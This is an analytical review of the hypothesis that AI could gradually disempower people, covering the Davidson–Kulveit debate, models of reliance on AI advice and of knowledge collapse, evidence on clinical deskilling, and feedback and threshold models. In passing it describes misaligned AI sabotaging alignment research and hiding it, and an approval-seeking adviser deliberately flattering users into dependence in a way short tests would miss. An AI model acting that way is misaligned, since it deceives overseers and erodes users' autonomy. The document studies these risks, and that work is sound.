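A slow takeover would take years, and in that time millions of AI systems could work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If they are reasonably well aligned to begin with, they will make progress, and the next generation will be better aligned and make more progress. If they are badly aligned, they may sabotage the research and hide what they have done, which is the familiar danger of AI systems that seek power. In either case, there would no longer be a middle ground between well-aligned AI and AI that seeks power.

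This argument is good if progress on alignment is easy to recognise, but Christiano's point about measurable goals suggests it may not be. A system that cuts corners on work nobody can check could, without trying to deceive anyone, produce alignment research that impresses readers but doesn't work. Davidson concedes that a middling level of alignment might persist, perhaps because alignment gets harder as AI systems take on more complicated tasks, or because society devotes less and less effort to it.

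One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people might know how to build well-aligned systems and still not use them, because the safer systems are slower or more expensive. A bank that used the safe version would lose customers to one that didn't. Davidson would call this misalignment, and technically it is, but more research would not fix it.

### The replies to Davidson

Kulveit answered that the dispute depends partly on what "aligned" means. He agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But people usually use a weaker standard, under which a system is aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes without doing anything outrageous. Kulveit thinks everyone could lose power even if AI met this weaker standard. Davidson disagrees, so agreeing on a definition would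 not resolve the dispute.

In his main argument, Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control a large state or company in the way Davidson imagines, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. A finance minister who ignores the bond market, her own officials and her party soon loses her job. AI systems in the finance ministry would presumably serve the ministry's interests, and the minister would approve what they produced.

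The alternative is to make the government's AI loyal to particular people, such as the American president. Kulveit says that this would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would fight it. The table lists these cases and two others.

| Whose wishes the government's AI follows | Who would hold power |
|---|---|
| Those of the president or prime minister | One person, unless others resist in time |
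| Those of the institution, such as a ministry with its targets and budget | Nobody in particular, as office-holders approve what the systems propose |
| Those of each citizen, through a personal AI representative | Citizens, if their representatives have votes or some other leverage |
| Its own | The machines |

Davidson asks how the case in the second row would come about, since the people in charge would notice that the systems were serving the ministry instead of them and could change the systems' instructions. He also asks why systems that really served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

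An agency's budget and targets may be more specific than its official purpose. A border agency, for example, exists to protect the public, but it can count arrests. An AI system that learned its job from the agency's records might pursue arrests rather than public safety, and the minister might be pleased with the figures.

Another reply is that leaders might give up control knowingly. One co-author imagines a deal that many would find tempting, in which a leader stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then an AI takes over and does as it likes. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct. Davidson answers that a leader could instead leave everything to an AI that shares her values. This would work if such an AI were available and at least as competitive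 as the alternative.

On the evidence so far, Davidson's argument is stronger for a world with two or three dominant powers and reliable AI, because nobody has explained in detail how the leaders in that world would all lose control. Kulveit's is stronger for a world with hundreds of companies and agencies, where no small group could make a binding agreement. For somebody who lives on a salary, rule by a few people and rule by machines might feel much the same for years. But rule by a few people leaves more room for change, because they can reconsider, quarrel or die, and machines that run everything may do none of these.

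### The slow route and the coup

Davidson worries more about *AI-enabled coups*, which are fast and deliberate, than about this slow and often unplanned route. He expects a coup to concentrate power further, while a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. But the slow route can make a later coup easier. A government that replaces its soldiers with AI to save money also removes the people who might have refused to follow a usurper, even if it never considered that effect.

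### Would a handover to good machines be a loss?

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a sign of defeat, as everyone discussed so far has treated it. He says that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better in every respect. He compares human government in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If he is right, a country that insisted on human ministers could end up with worse hospitals and avoidable wars.

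He adds that handing government over to AI might increase people's control. Voters in a region might elect human governments for thirty years without getting the clean rivers they want, because officials are lazy or factory owners have influence. If an AI administration then cleans the rivers within two years because the voters asked, the voters have more power over the outcome, even though they make fewer decisions. This fits the test of power as the ability to get a different result when one wants it. Scott Alexander's handoverism relies on a similar view of government as a service.

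The opponents have two kinds of answer. One is practical. Kulveit asks whose wishes the machines would follow. The voters get clean rivers only if the AI serves them rather than the governor or the factory owners. They also need it to keep following their wishes when it would advise otherwise, including a wish to return to human government. Davidson would require strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, which nobody has yet.

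The other answer is about values. Teslo values self-determination, so even the cleanest river would not fully make up for losing it. One of Kulveit's co-authors is puzzled that people who run their own lives with great determination seem content to let AI work out everything else. A handoverist can reply that most people already leave monetary policy and sewage treatment to experts without feeling diminished. Evidence could not resolve this part of the disagreement, because people could agree on every fact about the rivers and still disagree about how much self-determination matters.

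A ten-year-old's parents answer to courts, and their authority ends when the child grows up. Adults who handed government to machines would need similar limits on the machines' power, and a court that relied on the same machines for its evidence would be a poor check on them. The case for handing over control is therefore much stronger for water treatment than for the army. Voters can see the results of water treatment and hire engineers again, but a mistake with the army could leave them unable to correct it.

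## How reliance on machine advice could erode knowledge and culture

If voters hand a water system to machines, they can take it back only while some people still know how to run it. That knowledge could disappear without anyone choosing to give it up, because people who get good advice have less reason to learn a subject themselves. Two theoretical models from 2026 describe this process, one for a single person and one for a community.

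### One person and one adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an AI system that can only give advice is safe in any one exchange, since anybody can ignore it, but may not be safe over a long relationship. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

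In the model, a person does what the adviser's message tells her with probability e, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each round, e changes:

next e = (1 − d)e + g(1 − e)

Here g is how strongly the message builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose g is 0.1, d is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. She follows 10% of the advice after one round, 60% after ten and 77% after twenty. The share she follows, e, levels off at 83%. If the messages then stop building reliance, e takes about 34 rounds to fall by half.

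Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee no matter what her adviser says. In his simplest example, a person left alone would always choose a hard but worthwhile task. When e is 0.3, a bad adviser could divert her from it 30% of the time. She loses her guarantee even if her adviser is good, much as the directors of the hammer company lost theirs while profits rose.

The assistant in the driving example gains influence just by being useful. Oberman also works out when an adviser that aims for users' approval would have a reason to build reliance deliberately. Such an adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that makes the person more dependent, perhaps by flattering her. The second message earns less approval now, but people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly afterwards.

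In his numerical example, the flattering message loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval but raises e from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. The gains add up to 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and to 0.102 over 15. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to answer plainly in sessions of 15 rounds and to build dependence in sessions of 16. A developer who tested it only in short conversations would not detect the problem.

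Checking before release that the adviser has little influence doesn't solve this, because that influence, e, grows afterwards. A limit on e that the conversation cannot change would bound how much of her guarantee the person loses, and short sessions would remove the adviser's reason to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice she has already followed. A limit would also block good advice, and many people want an assistant that remembers them between sessions. Clearing the assistant's memory may also leave the person's trust in it intact.

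Oberman calls his equation a caricature. The person in the model can only follow the advice or carry on as before, whereas a real driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. This simplification probably makes the model too pessimistic. The model also assumes that what she wants never changes and that her own sense of direction never gets worse, which probably makes it too optimistic. Reliance in the model also doesn't drop faster after bad advice, although a real driver who has been sent the wrong way will probably check the next turn.

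### When a community stops learning

A driver who loses their sense of direction hardly affects anyone else. But people also learn from what others have worked out, so a community could lose knowledge if enough of its members stopped studying. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, February 2026) models this loss mathematically.

They distinguish *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, from *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and in their model, knowing the symptoms is worthless without understanding the disease. Learning produces both kinds together. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also discovers something other engineers could use. Nearly all her reward comes from the repair, so she has little reason to consider the benefit to others, which economists call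 an *externality*.

When an AI system gives a person good advice about a particular repair, it removes much of her reason to study the problem herself. She loses nothing, since she gets the repair with less work. But the community no longer gets the general knowledge she would have produced by studying the problem, and in the basic model AI does not supply any general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear. Let X be the stock of it, measured by how accurate the community's best estimate is. Let C be what people's learning adds in one period, and v how fast the world changes. Then

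next X = 1 / (1/(X + C) + v).

Suppose v is 0.1 and X is 5. A contribution of 5 per period keeps the stock at 5. If AI reduces the contribution to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 3.6 if the contribution stayed at 2. But the contribution will probably fall further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own case and so study less. The stock then falls further too.

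Whether this ends in collapse depends on the *elasticity of effort*, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the payoff from it falls by 1%. When X is very small, knowledge recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. This is because, at that level, the payoff from learning is proportional to the square root of X, while the effort needed to maintain X is proportional to X squared. If X falls to a hundredth of its level, the payoff falls to a tenth and the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a millionth, which is too little.

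| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Where general knowledge ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | At one positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a critical level | At a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above a threshold |
| Above 4 | Above the critical level | At zero, wherever it starts |

In the middle case, more accurate AI raises the threshold, so more starting stocks of knowledge decline to zero. Suppose a young branch of medicine has a stock of 4, which is growing because the threshold is 3. If better AI raises the threshold to 5, that same stock starts to shrink. A mature field that has reached its high level stays above the threshold until the AI passes the critical accuracy. The high level then disappears, and the long-run stock jumps from that level to zero.

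After a collapse, people still get accurate advice about their own situation but can no longer use it. Under the paper's assumptions, moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off in the long run, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

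### Extensions and remedies

AI sometimes creates general knowledge without human effort. This works best where a machine can check the answer, as in games or formal proofs. When Acemoglu and colleagues add such *synthetic data* to their model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still lowers it.

In this model, better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, always help by raising the stock of knowledge and lowering the level below which it collapses. But the returns diminish quickly. In a very large community, each doubling in size adds only about the same fixed amount to the AI accuracy it can tolerate. Even if AI improves the pooling, knowledge still dwindles as AI accuracy rises, unless the pooling improves fast enough.

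*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In this model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject. If the global system also updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn.

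The more drastic remedy in the knowledge-collapse paper is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. If knowledge has fallen below the threshold, a regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. The regulator would then allow the advice again, but permanently add enough random error to keep its accuracy at the best level. In a hospital, this could mean making an AI system miss tumours it could have found, and few patients would agree to that for the sake of future medical knowledge.

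*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) adds that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries competing over AI would have trouble agreeing on a limit. It favors better pooling, which gives everyone something they might want anyway.

### A possibility without numbers

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical". They do not estimate the elasticity of effort or how close any profession is to its threshold, so the paper shows that a collapse is possible under certain conditions, not that one is likely. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary between occupations. Doctors have to pass exams and can lose their licences, so they may keep studying however good the advice gets, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning at once.

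They also doubt that AI adds as little as the model assumes. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists much general knowledge. An AI assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produces a larger public contribution. The synthetic-data extension only partly addresses this objection, because it treats the AI's contribution as a fixed amount. If that contribution grew quickly as AI improved, general knowledge could grow too.

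Robbins gives a different reply in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. In the model, everyone is alike and makes decisions for a single period. Real communities include older experts who teach and maintain standards because they care about their students or their reputation, and good AI advice doesn't remove those motives. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, whose help with raising children may explain why humans live so long. Even a few of them would keep general knowledge above zero, for the same mathematical reason that synthetic data does.

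This is a good objection to the idea of total collapse, but a weaker one to the idea of a long decline, because today's older experts learned as novices by working through ordinary cases. If novices stop doing that now, there may be few such experts in thirty years.

People might also notice when advice fails and start learning again. *Rogers' paradox* is the finding that copying others can spread without making a population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also learn from an AI. The paradox persisted unless people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a failure. To do this, they must recognise the failure and still be able to learn. The same simulations explore how reliance can wear down the ability to learn.

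### Evidence on lost skill

The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it for other examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

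That is a fall of about a fifth. But the examinations were not assigned at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of it. The review found no other study that directly tested for lost skill in this way.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

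| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

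The two studies do not necessarily conflict. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they stopped using AI, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds fell by 31%. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

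The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A temporary loss is reassuring only if somebody removes the AI. A hospital that kept it permanently would discover the loss when the system failed.

Other results are also mixed or favourable. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study covered only six doctors. In a small laboratory experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had written essays with a chatbot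 did worse than others when they later wrote without one. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because it covers one artificial task over a short period.

None of these studies measures whether people contribute less to general knowledge. Data from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, comes closer. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. The decline has continued.

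Programmers may be solving as many new problems as before but discussing them in private chats or company documents. Other people then can't learn from the answers, but that is a smaller loss than if nobody had worked them out. The model also predicts that AI advice eventually becomes less useful in fields where people have stopped learning. Kallel and El Louadi know of no evidence that this whole loop has happened anywhere.

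### Ideas that no longer need people

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends to culture, meaning beliefs, customs and values as well as art. In this view, these compete for people's time and attention, somewhat as species compete for food. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on, which limited how much it could harm them.

When a diet makes its followers ill, some give it up, others die, and a town full of followers does worse than its neighbours, so fewer people are left to recommend it. But if AI systems wrote the diet's cookbooks, ran its social media accounts and answered every beginner's questions, it could keep attracting people however many of its earlier followers fell ill.

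Harmful habits and ideas have needed living people to spread them, but that limit was never very strict. Smoking kills many of its users, but usually only after decades in which they can pass on the habit. Tobacco companies also had money to advertise to new smokers. Books can preserve an idea after all its followers have died, and although someone still has to read them, an AI system could do both the writing and the reading.

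Cultural patterns can pass from one AI system to another through human writing. An early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training material for other AI systems, some of which could then imitate Sydney with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was spread mostly by people who found it entertaining, so the case doesn't show that such a pattern could spread without human interest.

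AI could also speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam and chain letters. A program that tests thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day could find a persuasive one long before schools or newspapers learn how to rebut it.

A natural objection is that people still choose what to read, watch and repeat. An AI system can write a million songs, but they become popular only if people play them. Companies that sell entertainment need paying customers, and people can use AI to filter out bad material as well as to produce it. As long as what spreads depends on human attention, people keep a good deal of power over culture, even if machines do all the writing.

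People do not always choose what is good for them, as the history of smoking shows, and they can choose only from what is available. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) points out that AI-generated text is now common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, which developers use to train later systems. Systems trained on such text can lose the rarer parts of human culture. Suppose a folk tale appears in one of every 1,000 texts an AI system produces, and a developer trains a new system on 1,000 of those texts drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none contains the tale, in which case the new system cannot pass it on. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping older human writing in the training data.

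People lose all control over which ideas spread only when they are no longer the audience. If one company's AI writes a market report, another company's AI summarizes it and a third company's AI acts on the summary, an idea can spread through all three without appealing to any person. How much control people lose over culture therefore depends less on how much AI writes than on how much of the reading and choosing it does.

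## Models of feedback and path dependence

Many of the mechanisms behind gradual disempowerment reinforce themselves. A firm that automates earns more and can lobby for rules that favour automation, and people who stop practising a skill have more reason to leave it to a machine. Such a loop can continue until a takeover, level off partway or die out. Simple mathematical models show what determines the outcome.

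### Two growth rates

Suppose people decide how to use 90% of the world's wealth and machines decide about the other 10%. Human-directed wealth grows by 5% a year and machine-directed wealth by 10%. After t years, the ratio of the first to the second is

9 × (1.05/1.10)^t,

which falls to 1 after about 47 years. The growth rates are hypothetical, so the example illustrates how a modest difference compounds and does not estimate a date.

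| Year | Wealth that people direct | Their share of the total | Growth of total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 239 | 78% | 6.1% |
| 47 | 892 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 94 | 8,831 | 10% | 9.5% |

People get richer every year in this example, and growth speeds up as their share shrinks. Official statistics would therefore keep improving while people lost relative power.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If machine-directed wealth grew by 6% a year, it would equal people's wealth after about 230 years. At 20%, this would take less than 17 years. If a government moved 3% of machine-directed wealth to people at the end of every year, people's share would eventually settle at about 66%. At 5%, it would rise back towards 100%. Both outcomes require a government that is still willing to collect the tax after 80 years.

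There is no path dependence here. A lucky decade for people would postpone the crossover but not prevent it.

### An urn of coloured balls

Chance matters more in the *Pólya urn*, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. A ball is repeatedly drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1 in 4. After those draws, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red is 80%. The chance that red ends up with less than half is only 1 in 16.

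Suppose a new government agency handles each new type of case by picking a precedent at random from its files and following the same procedure. If an AI system decided the precedent, the system decides the new case. Otherwise, an official does. Each decision then joins the files as a precedent. If the files start with one precedent of each kind, three early AI precedents raise the expected final share of AI decisions from 50% to 80%. If the files already hold 500 of each kind, the same three raise it only to about 50.15%. The example illustrates why timing matters and does not estimate how real agencies behave.

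All such agencies start with identical files and differ only in what happens next. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page distinguishes this kind of path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, where small differences at the start produce different results.

In this urn, AI's final share of decisions is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, so a takeover requires stronger feedback. If AI has decided 60% of the precedents, it has a 60% chance of deciding the next case. If the agency instead makes each method's chance proportional to the square of its share, AI's chance is 69%, and one method eventually takes over. If the agency uses the square root, AI's chance is 55%, and the shares drift back towards an even split.

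### How one option can take nearly everything

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) explained how this stronger feedback could arise in a market. In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies that both improve with use. Half naturally prefer one and half the other.

Suppose hospitals can buy an AI system that advises a doctor or one that decides by itself. Each hospital values the version it prefers at 2 points more than the other, and every sale makes that version worth 0.1 points more to later buyers. Once one version is 21 sales ahead, even hospitals that would have preferred the other buy it, and its lead can only grow. This takes about 440 sales on average. If every sale added 0.5 points, a lead of five would be enough, and reaching it would take 25 sales on average. In this hypothetical example, stronger feedback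 leaves much less time to intervene.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose all hospitals agree that the automatic version is worth 10 points at first and gains 0.1 with each sale, while the advisory version starts at 8 and gains 0.3. Every hospital buys the automatic version because it is worth more when they buy. After 11 sales of its own, the advisory version would be worth 11.3 points, compared with 11.1 for the automatic version after as many sales, but no hospital has a reason to buy the first advisory version.

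Arthur found that small subsidies stop working after lock-in, and that a large subsidy can drive out the current winner instead of restoring a balance. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) added that buyers' expectations can make lock-in more likely. For example, hospitals that expect the automatic version to win may buy it early for that reason.

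Arthur's model does not always lead to lock-in. Some technologies get more expensive as they spread, as hydropower does when the good dam sites run out, and such technologies tend to share a market. Two technologies can also coexist if both eventually stop improving. Whether human-supervised AI could survive alongside automatic AI therefore depends partly on how long each keeps improving with use, which nobody knows yet. Historians also dispute how well the usual examples, such as keyboards and railway gauges, fit the model.

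The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the idea to government. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that positive feedback is likely to be common in politics, so that small events can have large effects and some courses become almost impossible to reverse. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons, to which the following examples have been added:

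- **Collective action:** A strike by ten people achieves little, so people join unions that already have members and avoid those that are shrinking.
- **Dense institutions:** Laws, contracts and careers depend on each other. If a tax office's forms, courts and training all assume an AI assessor, replacing the assessor means changing everything else.
- **Unequal power:** A party in office can change the election rules in its own favour.
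- **Complexity:** A bad restaurant soon loses customers, but voters may never work out which policy made them poorer, so mistakes last longer.

Each of these mechanisms also protects whoever has power now, so a country that already has strong unions, courts and newspapers should find it easier to keep them. This fits the evidence that oil has helped dictatorships survive but has had no average effect on established democracies. Path dependence is therefore a reason to expect institutions to persist, but it only sometimes implies that people will lose control of them.

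### A decline that speeds up

So far, a small change in the feedback has produced either a steady drift or a winner. A threshold produces something different, a long period of mild decline and then a collapse. Let x be the share of important decisions that people can still make for themselves, and let p be the pressure on them to delegate. Suppose

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a) − p,

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. When x is above a, people's role sustains itself, perhaps because experienced officials train new ones. Below a, too few are left to do so. The equation illustrates how a threshold works and does not estimate where any real one lies.

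When a is 0.2 and there is no pressure, x rises to 1 from any starting point above 0.2 and falls to 0 from any starting point below it. Pressure lowers the level of x that people can maintain and raises the threshold below which x falls to 0.

| Pressure p | Level people can maintain | Level below which x falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
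| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Above about 0.105 | None | Any level |

The two levels meet at a pressure of about 0.105, when people still make around 70% of the decisions. Any further increase in pressure sends x to zero. x then stays at zero even if the pressure drops back to zero, an effect called hysteresis.

The collapse begins slowly. Suppose the pressure has been at 0.10 for a long time and rises to 0.11. It takes about 35 units of time for x to fall from 0.78 to 0.2, and x stays above 0.6 for the first 26. During roughly the first 23 units, lowering the pressure back to 0.10 is enough for x to recover. After that, a larger reduction is necessary, and once x is below 0.2, even removing the pressure completely is not enough. If a government waits for clear evidence of a collapse, reversing its last decision may no longer help.

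Yet the loss can be reversed. A steady effort of just over 0.009 in the other direction, such as a programme to retrain officials, would bring x back from zero. That is less than a tenth of the pressure that caused the collapse. Whether x recovers depends on whether anyone is still able and willing to make that effort.

In other threshold models, people also lose control from a fairly high level. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people become more adaptable when they explore problems themselves and less adaptable when AI does it for them. If learning depends on the square of existing ability, the lowest level a person can maintain is half the maximum. The paper also notes that people can finish tasks faster while becoming less adaptable, so their current output is a poor guide to how they would cope without help.

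*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people who forget skills they don't practise and delegate more when AI is better than they are. In simulations where AI was less than 80% as capable as a human expert, people kept over 80% of their skill. When AI was 90% as capable, they kept only about 16%. The steepest drop in skill came when AI capability was near 85% of an expert's.

Park and colleagues describe the loss of skill as nearly irreversible, but their equation implies a faster recovery than their text suggests. They say recovery from zero takes roughly 1/(αε), where α is the speed of learning and ε is the ability to relearn a skill from nothing. With ε set at 0.01, that is 100/α. Under the equation, however, people would regain half of full skill in only about 4.6/α if the AI disappeared and they did every task themselves. In this model, people stay dependent mainly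 because they keep delegating for as long as the AI is better than they are.

### What resistance changes

People might fight back as they lose influence. One way to represent this is to add a term r(1 − x) to the threshold equation, where r is the strength of resistance. The more people have lost, the harder they resist:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a) − p + r(1 − x).

With r at 0.05, people can withstand a pressure of about 0.120 instead of 0.105. The bigger difference is that x now returns to 1 after a collapse once the pressure is gone. This happens for any r above 0.01.

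But people need some power to resist, since a strike works only if someone needs the strikers' work. If resistance depends on the power people still have as well as the power they have lost, the extra term is rx(1 − x). Adding it has the same effect as lowering a from 0.20 to 0.15.

| Kind of resistance, with r = 0.05 | Pressure that causes a collapse | After a collapse, if the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|
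| None | 0.105 | x stays at zero |
| Grows as people lose power | 0.120 | x returns to 1 |
| Also requires remaining power | 0.116 | x stays at zero |

These numbers are again illustrative, not estimates. Both kinds of resistance delay the collapse by similar amounts, so observers could not easily tell them apart beforehand, but the difference matters a great deal afterwards. Someone who expects a backlash to restore human control is assuming something like the first kind. The argument about implicit alignment implies the second, because if it is right, people lose their means of resisting along with everything else.

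*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) has a similar result for knowledge. Its model settles into an acceptable state if there is enough outside correction, such as training people or checking the data AI systems learn from. With too little correction, people contribute less and less, and the system settles into a state with little diversity of ideas.

### When the economy, the state and culture affect each other

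Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ways parts of society influence each other do not inherently protect human interests, so resistance in one part may not make up for losses in another. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both legislation and attitudes to smoking, and governments have used their control of information to justify seizing property.

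This is a good reason not to rely on checks and balances, but it does not show that the connections make things worse. A connection that operates regardless of human interests can spread a correction as easily as a harm. For example, governments in many countries later taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in offices, and attitudes to smoking also changed.

A small model shows what a vicious circle would require. Measure the influence that people have lost in the economy, the state and culture, each in points. Suppose each area recovers a fifth of its loss every year but also gains k points for every point lost in each of the other two. The total loss then changes every year by a factor of

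0.8 + 2k.

If k is 0.05, the factor is 0.9, and an initial loss of 10 points shrinks to about 3.5 after ten years. If k is 0.15, the factor is 1.1, and the loss grows to about 26. The loss grows only when k is above 0.1. A harmful connection between the three areas therefore causes a runaway loss only if it is stronger than their ability to recover. The model illustrates this condition but does not estimate k. It also makes the debatable assumption that a point of influence over culture is equal to a point over the state.

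Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections will mostly do harm because similar incentives operate everywhere. Companies that build AI want to avoid regulation, states want an advantage over their rivals, and some people want to reduce the stigma around close relationships with AI systems. This argument is more persuasive than the point about indifference, although other incentives could counteract this harm. Workers who fear for their jobs and companies that compete with AI firms have an interest in regulation.

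Correcting a problem in one area can also increase the risk in another. If a government bans manipulative AI-generated propaganda, somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. If ministers decide, they gain power over what voters read before the next election. Giving voters more direct control over ministers would reduce that danger, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate voters.

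In the small model, a ban that removed 6 points of loss from culture would be worthwhile if it added 2 points to the state, but would make matters worse if it added 7. If the loss was growing by 10% a year, even the worthwhile ban, which cuts the total from 10 points to 6, would only delay the loss by about five years. To stop the growth, the government would have to weaken the connections between areas, perhaps by limiting political donations, or help each area recover faster.

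### Crises that wear institutions down

Governments can do these things only if they still have people who can plan ahead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that repeated crises could deprive them of those people. Suppose a ministry employs 40 analysts to study flood prevention. After a flood, the minister moves half of them to relief work, which voters can see on television. Some of the others resign because their projects keep getting interrupted. By the next flood, the ministry knows less about prevention, and it lets an AI system allocate the relief money because the system is faster. Officials then get less practice at making these decisions.

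The paper represents this loss with an equation for C, the ability of people in an institution to question and change what AI systems recommend:

next C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u).

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and u is 1 in a year when people don't use their ability and 0 when they do. If the institution delegates half its decisions and people don't use their ability, C falls by 13% a year. From a starting value of 100, it falls to about 50 after five years and 12 after fifteen. As C falls, the institution delegates more, which speeds up the decline. In the paper's main simulation, C drops below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, only delay this to 25 to 35 years.

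The equation has a serious flaw, which is that the number in brackets can never be greater than 1, so C can fall or stay the same but never rise. Any constant amount of delegation, however small, eventually brings C close to zero. The equation therefore guarantees the endpoint that the paper concludes is robust, and the simulations show only how long the decline takes under different assumptions. The paper reports that its point of no return arrives after 8 to 12 years with fast erosion and 40 to 50 years with slow erosion.

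A ministry can also hire and train people, which the example with a 13% annual loss leaves out. If hiring and training add 5 points a year, C settles at about 38 instead of falling to zero. If they add 10 points a year, C settles at about 77. These additions are hypothetical and are not estimates of how fast a real ministry could rebuild.

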